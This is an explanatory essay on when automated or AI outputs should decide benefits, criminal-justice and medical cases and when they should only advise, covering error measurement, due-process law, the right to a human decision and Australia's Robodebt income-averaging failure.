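# When an AI's output should decide a consequential case and when it should only advise

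## What it means for an automated output to decide a case

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to decide matters about particular people, such as whether a household gets food aid, whether a defendant is released before trial, or whether an insurer pays for an operation. The computer may apply a written rule, add up points on a risk scale, or use a large language model to read the file. Some organisations act on the result directly. Others give it to an official, a judge or a doctor, who should treat it as advice. In practice the two arrangements can be hard to tell apart, because an output can determine the outcome well before anyone makes a decision in the legal sense, and people with the power to reject it do not always do so.

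### One claim, from data to appeal

In April 2020 a man in San Diego applied for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-aid programme SNAP. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) reprints the ruling in his case. He worked about 14 hours a week at $12 an hour, which the county converted to $728.11 a month. In June a data match from the state's Payment Verification System showed that he also received $900 in unemployment benefits every two weeks, or $1,950.30 a month. His total monthly income was $2,678.41, above the $1,354 limit for a household of one. On June 30 the county sent notice that his food aid would stop at the end of July. He asked for a hearing within a week and kept his food aid until the ruling, knowing he might have to repay it, but the ruling went against him.

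Nothing in the ruling indicates that a computer ended the man's benefits, and a county worker may have done all of it. The steps are the same either way, and an automated output can be binding at any of them. Data come in, a rule or a prediction turns them into a number, a threshold turns the number into a yes or no, a person or a system issues the decision, a notice goes out, and the claimant may appeal.

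An automated output can bind a caseworker at the data stage. California treats reports from the Payment Verification System as "verified upon receipt", and the county must act on them without waiting for the next periodic review. The Illinois Department of Human Services' *Acting on Reported Changes* similarly requires staff to act once information counts as verified and needs no follow-up. The worker still formally makes the decision, but the data match has largely determined it.

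The arithmetic is mostly the least controversial step, but it can still require judgment. California counts only income that the county and the recipient can reasonably anticipate, and the man testified that his unemployment benefit might be about to end. Whether to count it depends on how certain the income must be. A program that multiplies the latest payment by 2.167 applies a fixed answer to that question in every case, including his.

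*Batch EDBC*, a Kansas Department for Children and Families manual page for the state's benefits system, describes full automation at the decision stage. A batch run sends many cases at once through a rules engine, authorises and saves the results, and generates the notices. It skips some cases, such as those with a missing date of birth or no assigned worker, which staff find in a report and handle by hand if necessary.

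The recipient then gets a notice, which federal rules generally require to be mailed at least 10 days before the benefit is cut (Code of Federal Regulations, *Notice of adverse action*, 2025). If the recipient never opens the letter, the decision gets no review beyond those 10 days. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out that the notice is often the only public justification for the decision, and they built a program to check such explanations against the regulations. A failed check means that the explanation does not support the outcome, though the outcome may still be correct.

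An appeal can reverse an automated decision and also improve later ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that correcting one human adjudicator's mistake does little for anyone else, while a court order to fix an algorithm improves every case the algorithm handles. This benefit depends on someone appealing and on the appeal finding the fault. The San Diego hearing never tested the data match, because the man agreed that the figures were right.

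### Determinative, presumptive and advisory outputs

A determinative output settles the case unless someone later reopens it, as a Kansas batch result does. An advisory output goes to a person whose job is to reach their own decision. A presumptive output falls between the two, taking effect unless a person acts to change it or gives reasons for changing it.

Office procedure can give the same recommendation more or less authority. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces that use identical software. In one, staff can question the system's recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them.

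IPIC, software the UK Home Office uses to pick out immigration cases and recommend the next action, is hard to classify. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that the tool "provides recommendations only", that staff accept or reject each one, and that there are no targets for either. *Automating the hostile environment*, the campaign group Privacy International's reading of documents it obtained from the Home Office, adds that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one. Both accounts can be true. An official still has to accept a recommendation before it takes effect, but rejecting it takes more work. That puts IPIC closer to presumptive than the word "recommendation" suggests.

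*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes this gap between rules and practice in firms. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over what actually happens. In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate who proposes a project. Learning about the options takes the superior effort, and she learns enough to judge them with probability E. The subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal because her own guess would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases.

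If the subordinate is replaced with software that always has a proposal (e = 1), and the reviewer has time to study one file in ten (E = 0.1), the software settles 90% of cases, even though the reviewer has the right to overrule all of them. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor prone to automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking), because accepting the proposal is her best choice given what she knows. The analogy is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate pursues his own interests and benefits software has none, though the people who set its thresholds may well have some.

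*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a test for approval in laboratories that also applies well to whether a reviewer has effective authority. Under this test, approval is substantive only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the decision in practice. The paper adds that whoever controls which options people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

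### Why agreement does not show who decides

The number of overrides can't by itself show whether the reviewer or the system is deciding cases. Suppose reviewers accept 96% of a system's outputs. A reviewer who studies every file and disagrees with 4% of the outputs will produce that figure, and so will one who studies one file in ten, disagrees with 40% of those outputs, and accepts the rest without looking. The first reviewer decides every case herself, while the second leaves nine in ten to the software. If the files he studies are typical, he would have changed another 36 outputs in every 100 had he studied them all.

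High agreement may also just mean easy cases. Any competent person would agree that $2,678 is more than $1,354.

To tell deference from agreement, one has to know what the person would have decided alone. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note that one cannot infer reliance from a case where the person's own judgement already matched the advice. Only initial disagreements are informative, and they show both how often the person accepts correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Suppose that in 20 cases the person starts out wrong and the system is right, and the person switches in 15, which gives a rate of 0.75 for useful reliance on the system. If in 10 other cases the person starts out right and the system is wrong, and the person holds firm in 4, the rate of useful reliance on oneself is 0.4. This second rate should worry whoever designed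 the review, because the person gave up a correct judgement in 6 of the 10 cases.

When nobody recorded a first judgement, a comparison group that saw no AI advice can be used instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method for experiments that included such a group. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the system on a case, but only 10% of the advised group do, advice has removed 30 of a possible 40 points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of 75%. An agency that stores only its final decisions cannot calculate the acceptance rate either way. Its override rate is still useful, but does not show whether its staff or the system decides cases.

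Interviews and observation can fill some of the gap. From 2014, Polish job centres used a score based on 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could apply for. The designers meant the score as advice, with a clerk making the final choice. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others used it as one part of a broader diagnosis and some adjusted the category to what the unemployed person expected. The program's authority therefore varied between clerks, even though the formal rules were the same.

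### Fixed rules, statistical scores and language models

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs. It goes wrong when the data are wrong or the programmed rule differs from the law. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes a food-aid case in which adding an automated match in effect imposed an eligibility requirement that was not in federal law. Such an error affects everyone with the relevant feature, but it is easy to repair once someone finds it, in this case by removing the match.

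For the claimant, an automated output settles the case even when it only applies a fixed rule, because the people who wrote the rule never saw the claimant's file. Kalev and Vranjanin's *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?* argues that the machine merely executes a decision people have already made. In its example, a website rejects a European credit card because people set a policy of taking only American ones. The paper is right about where the judgement happened, but its argument works best for criteria as clear as a card's country of issue. It works much less well for "reasonably anticipated" income, where the programmer has to supply a judgement that the law left open.

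Statistical scores estimate how likely an event is, such as a missed court date, from recorded facts about a person. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) finds that most risk tools now working in criminal justice use older actuarial techniques, which resemble a weighted checklist, rather than machine learning. A score can be wrong about an individual even when the data and code are perfect, because people with identical records go on to do different things. It also misses anything nobody recorded. A judge can notice remorse or a gang tattoo, but can also be tired or react to a defendant's manner when it predicts nothing.

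Language models can take in what the other two kinds cannot, such as letters, medical notes and a claimant's own account. But they tend to be inconsistent and to give explanations that are unconnected to the decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a standard language-model set-up reading a benefit file would assess similar applications differently and produce a summary with no formal connection to the legal criteria. A claimant could not then dispute the finding on a specific condition. This is an argument about a typical design, not a measured error rate, and results depend a good deal on the design. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report from earlier research that models translating law into formal logic often depart from its meaning when they can write freely, and do far better with a fixed vocabulary and explicit instructions. In their own system, the model only translates,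 and a separate logic solver does the checking.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, 100 people receive food aid, 10 of whom earn too much to qualify, and a system estimates each person's chance of being over the income limit. A false positive is an eligible person whom the system flags as over the limit, and a false negative is an ineligible person whom it misses. The number of each depends on the threshold, which is the estimated chance at which the system flags someone.

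| Threshold | People flagged | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| 20% | 22 | 13 | 1 | 86% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% |

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. Flagging nobody is more accurate than using the 20% threshold, but it catches none of the people the system exists to find. The right threshold also can't be determined from the data. Lowering it from 50% to 20% catches three more ineligible people and wrongly flags nine more eligible ones, and whether that is justified depends on what happens to the nine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative, not empirical.

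When a condition is rare, an output that correctly clears 90% of healthy people can still be wrong most of the times it flags someone. Von Felten and colleagues cite breast-cancer screening, where about 1% of the women have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 107 positive results, about 7%, are correct.

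Two further measures do not depend on the threshold. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome happens. In a well-calibrated system, about 10% of people with a 10% score should turn out positive. AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If two positives score 0.8 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

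A system can have good calibration and a poor AUC, or the reverse. If 10 of 100 recipients have the predicted outcome, giving all 100 a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but the AUC is 0.5 because the scores don't distinguish one recipient from another. Halving every score in a good system leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the probabilities badly wrong.

### When a test finds no errors

A system that makes no mistakes in a few hundred test cases may still have an error rate above zero, which matters if an agency wants to let it decide alone because of that result. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) discusses the same problem for surgeons who reported no complications from a new technique. It restates the rule of three, which says that if n independent cases show no error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate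 is about 3/n, for n above 30.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Cases with no error | Upper 95% limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
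| 500 | 0.6% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

A program that makes no errors in 600 test cases could still have an error rate of one in 200, or 5,000 wrong decisions in a million. This estimate assumes that the tested cases resemble future ones, that the testers would recognise an error, and that the cases are independent. The last assumption is very doubtful for programs that apply fixed rules. If such a program mishandles people with two jobs and the test sample contains none, testing another 600 people with one job will not reveal the fault.

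## The case for and against binding decisions by machine

Whether a system should decide cases alone depends on its error rate, how well officials would do the same job with its advice, and what happens to people after a mistake. Most arguments for binding outputs concern how much people lose from mistakes. Many opponents argue that the government owes claimants some things regardless of the size of those losses.

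### Comparing the expected losses

A determinative output is the better choice if its expected loss is smaller than the expected loss from a person deciding with advice, plus the cost of that person's time and of the wait. For an average case, this means

e₁ × L₁ < e₂ × L₂ + r + d

where e₁ is the system's error rate and e₂ the advised official's, L₁ and L₂ are the average losses from their errors, r is the cost of review and d is the cost of delay. The average loss depends heavily on how many errors somebody corrects. A family that gets its food aid back after a month has lost less than one that never appeals.

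In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system deciding alone gets 4 cases in 100 wrong, and an official who sees its output gets 3 wrong. An uncorrected error costs $5,000, and one reversed on appeal costs $1,000. Appeals reverse a fifth of errors, so the average error costs $4,200. An official's review costs $30 a case, and the wait costs the claimant another $20.

For every 100 cases, the system's errors cost $16,800. Having an official decide prevents one mistake, which saves $4,200, but review and delay add $5,000, bringing the total to $17,600. Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

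| Change to the example | Cost per 100 cases if the system decides | Cost per 100 cases if an official decides with advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16,800 | $17,600 |
| Appeals reverse only a tenth of the system's errors | $18,400 | $17,600 |
| Every error costs twice as much | $33,600 | $30,200 |
| The official is no more accurate than the system | $16,800 | $21,800 |

If an agency's notices are hard to understand, fewer people appeal and fewer errors come to light. An agency that measured accuracy by reversals on appeal would then mistake the drop in reversals for an improvement in its system.

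The agency pays for the reviewer, while claimants bear most of the harm from wrongful refusals, so comparing options only by their effect on the agency's budget will favour automation too often. The example also assigns the same cost to every error, though wrongly refusing someone rarely does the same harm as wrongly paying them.

### Consistency and speed

One of the main arguments for binding outputs concerns noise, the variation between judgements that ought to be the same. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein split mean squared error, the average of the squared mistakes, into bias and noise. According to a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, they divide noise into three kinds. Level noise comes from some officials being stricter overall than others, stable pattern noise from officials being strict about different kinds of case, and occasion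 noise from the effect of things like mood and weather on the same official.

Suppose a disabled man needs 20 hours of home care a week. Half the assessors in an office would give him 16 hours and half would give him 24. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but each is off by 4 hours and the mean squared error is 16. A formula that always gives 22 hours has a bias of 2, no noise, and a mean squared error of 4. By this measure the formula is better, even though it is wrong every time. A formula that always gives 25 hours has a mean squared error of 25, so it is worse than the assessors although it is equally consistent.

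If assessors can freely adjust the formula's answer, the noise comes back, so this argument supports binding outputs rather than advisory ones. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points to federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. He concedes that a difference between two sentences does not by itself show that either is wrong.

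Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, apply the argument to government more widely. They cite figures showing that disability awards differ markedly from one official to another, and argue that fixing one algorithm may be easier than retraining many people. They are less convincing on whether software does better at the same work. They open with disasters such as the *Challenger* explosion, but do not claim that AI would have prevented them. Several of their examples from government are sorting jobs, such as coding workplace injury reports or organising 22 million public comments. Misfiling a comment harms hardly anyone, so success at these jobs is weak evidence that software should be trusted to refuse disability claims.

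Removing noise also does not reduce bias. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) is optimistic about algorithms in government agencies but warns that they can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs, or the outcomes they predict, already reflect it. A discriminatory system applies the same bias to every applicant in the affected group, whereas some of them would get a fair hearing in an office where only some officials are prejudiced.

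The other main attraction is speed. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI to cut the time for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool uses hearing transcripts and evidence to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee then signs the recommendation or revises it, and the state's employment department investigates any discrepancy. The investigations might improve the tool, but they also give referees a reason to sign rather than revise. A faster ruling is valuable to someone waiting for unemployment pay. But nobody can read a long hearing transcript in five minutes, so either the referees will take longer than planned or the recommendation will in effect be the ruling.

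### When one mistake reaches everyone

A consistent system also repeats its mistakes. Suppose 500 officials each decide 200 cases a year and get 2% of them wrong, independently of one another. About 2,000 of the 100,000 claimants get a wrong decision each year, and in 19 years out of 20 the number will be between about 1,900 and 2,100.

Now suppose a single system decides all 100,000 cases. It makes no mistakes in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a faulty update makes it mishandle the claims of everyone with irregular earnings, who are a fifth of all claimants. The long-run error rate is still 2%, but all 20,000 errors fall in one year. If the appeals office can hear 3,000 cases a year, it can deal with the officials' errors as they happen, but it would need almost seven years to deal with the system's.

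Reapplying is also less likely to correct a system's mistake than an official's. Someone who reapplies after an official's mistake will probably get a different official, who has only a 2% chance of getting the case wrong. The same system with the same data will give the same wrong answer until somebody fixes it.

Errors with a common cause form a pattern that someone may notice, and one repair can end them all. If a fault would cause 20,000 errors spread evenly over a year, an agency that finds and fixes it after a week limits them to about 400. How quickly an agency finds a fault can therefore matter more than its average error rate.

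Officials' errors are not fully independent either, because staff in one office share training and guidance. Coglianese and Lai cite research showing that groups tend to exaggerate a bias their members share. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from a research lab of the bank Santander, instead treats employees as a safeguard because AI systems tend to fail together in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations. The paper relies on earlier research for this claim and does not measure how closely errors coincide among either people or machines.

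### Conditions for letting an output bind

An agency rarely knows all the numbers in the cost comparison before it starts using a system, so writers on automation propose conditions that make a binding output more likely to be worth the risk.

A common condition for letting software decide is that someone can check its answer against settled criteria. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) recommends automating rules and leaving standards to people. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, fixes the relevant facts in advance, while a standard, such as driving reasonably, leaves them open. If a law says that an official "may" do something, or lets people plead extenuating circumstances, Citron takes this as a sign that software should not decide. She also wrote that software could not automate such policies. Language models have changed that, as Nevada's tool shows, but caution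 is still warranted because nobody can measure how often software is wrong when reasonable officials disagree about the right answer.

Medicine has similar problems. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) gives the example of sepsis in children, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The current criteria require at least a suspected infection. In practice, this means that a doctor has ordered a test for one, and doctors are known to order too many of these tests. A model that perfectly matched the recorded diagnoses would therefore partly be predicting doctors' testing habits.

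Even an exact rule needs inputs that are verified and available when the system uses them. Sokol and colleagues note that developers commonly build medical models as if a test result were known when the nurse takes the sample, although the laboratory reports it later. Such a model can do well on old records but be useless in patient care.

The agency should also measure performance on the people whose cases the system will decide. Many findings about sepsis in adults do not carry over to children, who fall into six physiologically distinct groups. Success at one task does not carry over to another either. Sokol and colleagues put diagnostic error at 1% to 2% in visual specialties such as radiology and at around 15% in many other fields, so a system that matches doctors at reading scans has matched them in a field where they make relatively few errors.

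Whether the harm can be reversed affects how serious each error is. Back pay makes up for much of a wrongly stopped pension, but nothing makes up for an operation that came too late. Fast feedback limits how many people a fault affects, but only if it covers both wrongly flagging people and wrongly clearing them. Citron observes that officials may well study and fix airport screening software if it misses a terrorist, but probably won't if it flags a four-year-old child. Fixing only one kind of error skews the system further towards the other, even if each fix is sensible.

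A single system can hardly meet the last common condition, that errors in different cases be independent. An agency can still limit how many people share an error by starting with a small group of claimants.

### Frameworks for allocating authority

Several organisations have turned conditions like these into procedures. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing for company leaders from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity depends on how clearly the data determine the answer, and risk depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

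| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, and a person watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set limits, and people handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | AI produces options, and people monitor and revise them |
| Strategic | High | High | People decide, with AI support |

The matrix allows AI to act alone even when errors would be serious, provided the answer is clear. The briefing's example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that considered whether AI agents could upgrade customers' plans. Its managers insisted that the company never get a price wrong, and used this limit to choose which customer interactions to automate. But a mistake in a phone plan is much less serious than wrongly stopping someone's food aid, and the briefing defines high risk by financial, operational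 and reputational impact, which mostly means harm to the company.

Sorting a decision can also be harder than the matrix makes it look. Even comparing a man's income with the CalFresh limit can be ambiguous, when it's unclear whether a benefit that may soon end counts as anticipated income. MIT CISR bases the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and takes all its examples from one of those companies. The interviews are evidence of how managers think about the choice, but they don't show that companies using the matrix make better decisions.

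Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose a protocol that first requires automating a job to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. It then scores the job from 0 to 1 on four risks: lost know-how, weaker recovery from failures, exposure to regulation, and damage to trust. A score of 0.70 or more for know-how or recovery keeps the job with people. A score that high for regulation means that AI acts under human supervision, and for trust it means that AI advises and a person decides. If a job scores below 0.70 on all four risks but its weighted average is 0.60 or more, AI also acts under human supervision. A British loan-approval job, for example, scores about 0.85 for regulation, so AI would process the loans and a person would supervise.

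The scores are less precise than they look. Staff at the Santander lab agreed on the weights among themselves, tried the protocol on simplified descriptions of four jobs, and used the same four descriptions to set the 0.60 limit. For three of the four jobs, raising the thresholds by up to 14% would not change the result. This shows that the results are fairly stable but does not establish whether they are correct.

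*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, leaves risks unranked because so much depends on the setting. It advises organisations to ask first whether AI belongs in the decision at all. The guide draws on case studies of failures, which can show how automation goes wrong but not how often. Caetano and colleagues also learned from risk and compliance staff that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk, which is a problem for any framework in which organisations score themselves.

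Coglianese and Lai (2022) propose a more direct test in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*. Once a task meets the basic preconditions for machine learning, officials should ask whether the software would do it demonstrably better than the people who do it now. Answering this requires evidence about the particular task, which a matrix or score cannot provide.

### Due process and *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts make a similar comparison when they decide how much procedure the government owes someone before it takes away a benefit. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine,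 not a strained back, but his benefits stopped. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first, as the Court had required for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

The justices weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

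The justices ruled against Eldridge. They noted that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, that a claimant who eventually wins gets back pay, and that medical reports make the decision easier to document than most welfare decisions. They acknowledged that claimants waited more than a year for a final decision after a hearing, and cited 1965 figures showing that the median disabled worker's family had only $940 in cash and investments. But they held that the risk of error should be judged by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

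Citron notes that Judge Richard Posner describes this test as minimising the combined cost of wrong decisions and of the procedure, much like the comparison for the invented benefits office. She argues that courts will misapply the test to software if they consider one claimant at a time. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a fault in a benefits program, far more than the $4,000 the claimant stands to lose. If the same fault would cost 2,000 other people $4,000 each, finding it is worth another $8 million. An ordinary hearing is different because the government has to pay for a new one each time.

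Citron also objects that automation can leave people unable to defend themselves. Claimants cannot answer a decision if they do not know the grounds for it, and a hearing does them little good if the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right. Programmers often change a rule when they translate it into code, and so make policy that the public never had a chance to debate. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a follow-up to *Technological Due Process*, reports that programmers put wrong rules into benefits systems more often through mistakes or inattention than on purpose.

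She would keep the software, but she wants it to record the facts and rules behind each step, and she wants hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on its output. Both changes would help people correct more errors, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has reason to consider them.

Coglianese and Lai think machine learning could make government more accountable, because developers have to state an algorithm's goal with mathematical precision. Courts, by contrast, have let Congress give agencies goals as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Caetano and colleagues are more doubtful about what happens in practice, because managers may not be used to stating objectives so exactly and developers may misunderstand what they want. A precise goal makes criticism easier only if the agency publishes it and someone can explain why the agency chose it.

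### A right to a human decision

Besides better procedures, some critics want a right to have a person make certain decisions. European data-protection law includes a version of this right. Huq examines the main arguments for it and finds that none justifies a general right.

One of Huq's examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance because of an error. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes such cases seriously but doubts that a right to human review would reduce errors overall. People with false claims would ask for review too, and who asks might depend more on wealth or education than on the strength of the case. Where the law specifies in advance which facts are relevant, he adds, a claimant's new facts will rarely matter. If the system is missing something important,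 he would rather fix the system for everyone.

Some of this is conjecture, since Huq has no data on who would ask for review. The point about fixed rules also does not apply to Taylor, because her problem was a false record, which can change the result under even the most rigid rule.

Others argue that a human decision respects the claimant's dignity. Huq replies that a hurried interview with an official who dislikes the claimant may be more humiliating than being assessed by an impersonal program. Both experiences surely happen, and Huq does not show which is more common.

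Another objection is that deciding by statistics treats people as members of a group rather than as individuals. Huq answers that software can also use facts about the individual, but he borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to show a limit of statistical evidence. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, out of the room, can reasonably guess that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would probably have noticed if the screen were another colour.

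The difference matters for blame and deterrence. If the state punishes people because of how others like them usually behave, they gain nothing by behaving better. It matters less for predictions, which Huq says made up most government uses of machine learning. On this reasoning, a statistical profile might be good enough for choosing which benefit claims to check, but not for finding that a particular claimant committed fraud.

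Huq would still keep machines out of decisions where there is too little data, no measurable outcome to predict, or a moral judgement to make. Elsewhere he suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". By "well-calibrated" he means that the system does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards, which is broader than statistical calibration. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

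Much of the disagreement is about whether someone has a complaint when a good system gets their case wrong. Huq thinks the main question is whether the system as a whole was flawed, and points out that criminal trials also tolerate some wrongful convictions. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) rejects this kind of trade for vulnerable people, arguing that they should not have to give up basic rights because a utilitarian calculation predicts they would be better off. Lower error rates cannot settle this disagreement. Huq's comparison with trials is weaker than it first seems, because a defendant who risks a wrongful conviction also gets a lawyer, a hearing and a chance to appeal.

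Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that human lives are much harder to reduce to data than something like the weather. They also say that people often do a poor job of reviewing an algorithm's output. If both claims are true, some decisions should stay entirely with people, and having an official check the software's answer is a poor substitute.

The public often prefers human decisions as well. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that people may prefer a human even though algorithms generally do better. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have used broad political support as one justification for new human rights, so this preference could matter legally even if it is mistaken. But following it can lead to worse results. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and the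 people who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

Some legal scholars have looked for other ways to protect claimants. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every ground, from accuracy to dignity, and wants the law to support human agency in additional or different ways. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. Software could still make the decision, and the claimant could dispute it afterwards. Such a right might have helped Catherine Taylor if someone had told her what the background check found.

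## Automated benefits decisions and the errors they made at scale

A right to contest a decision helps only people who hear about it in time and have the evidence to answer it. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, two of the largest failures in automated benefits, both asked people to respond, but someone who didn't reply could end up with a debt. Both systems also spread people's wages evenly over weeks when they may not have been working.

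### Robodebt's averaging error

Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's payment depends on them. The tax office holds totals for longer periods. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes an automated process that the Department of Human Services used from about July 2015 to November 2019. It divided the tax office's total evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the person had to explain why. The department raised a debt against anyone who did not provide enough information, and could collect it by cutting later benefits or by taking money from tax refunds and bank accounts. The averaged figure was therefore a presumptive output, but the claimant, rather than an official, had to act to change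 it.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a financial year, A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned an undeclared A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefit.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified version, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, the first A$150 of earnings doesn't count, and every further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$5,525, although the recipient owes nothing.

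The error occurs because averaging moves wages from fortnights when she had no benefit to lose into fortnights when she did. Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount all year, and it can even help someone whose earnings vary. Under the same simplified rules, a man who is on benefit all year and earns A$300 every other fortnight should lose A$75 each time he works, but his average of A$150 would cost him nothing. An agency that is only looking for overpayments has little reason to notice mistakes like that one.

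Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme's data for a public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. This assumption is a poor fit for people who don't work standard full-time hours and for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. He had warned about the practice in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

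The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. For some people, the department later recalculated the debt without averaging their income and got a figure at least as large as the sum it had collected. The original demand was still unlawful, because income averaging alone could not establish that anyone owed anything.

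### What officials knew about Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's report as calling the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Officials had identified the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services pointed out that the law required actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply with it. Policy staff added that an averaged debt might be wrong. A minute to ministers in February 2015 included the department's advice that the plan would need a change in the law. By March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely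 claimed that income would be assessed the same way as before.

Appeals repeatedly caught this fault, which software testing would have missed because the program did what the department wanted. The Federal Court notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme continued. The department could lose one claimant's case and go on averaging everyone else's income, whereas *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that an order to fix an algorithm improves every case it handles. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, and The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that one was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

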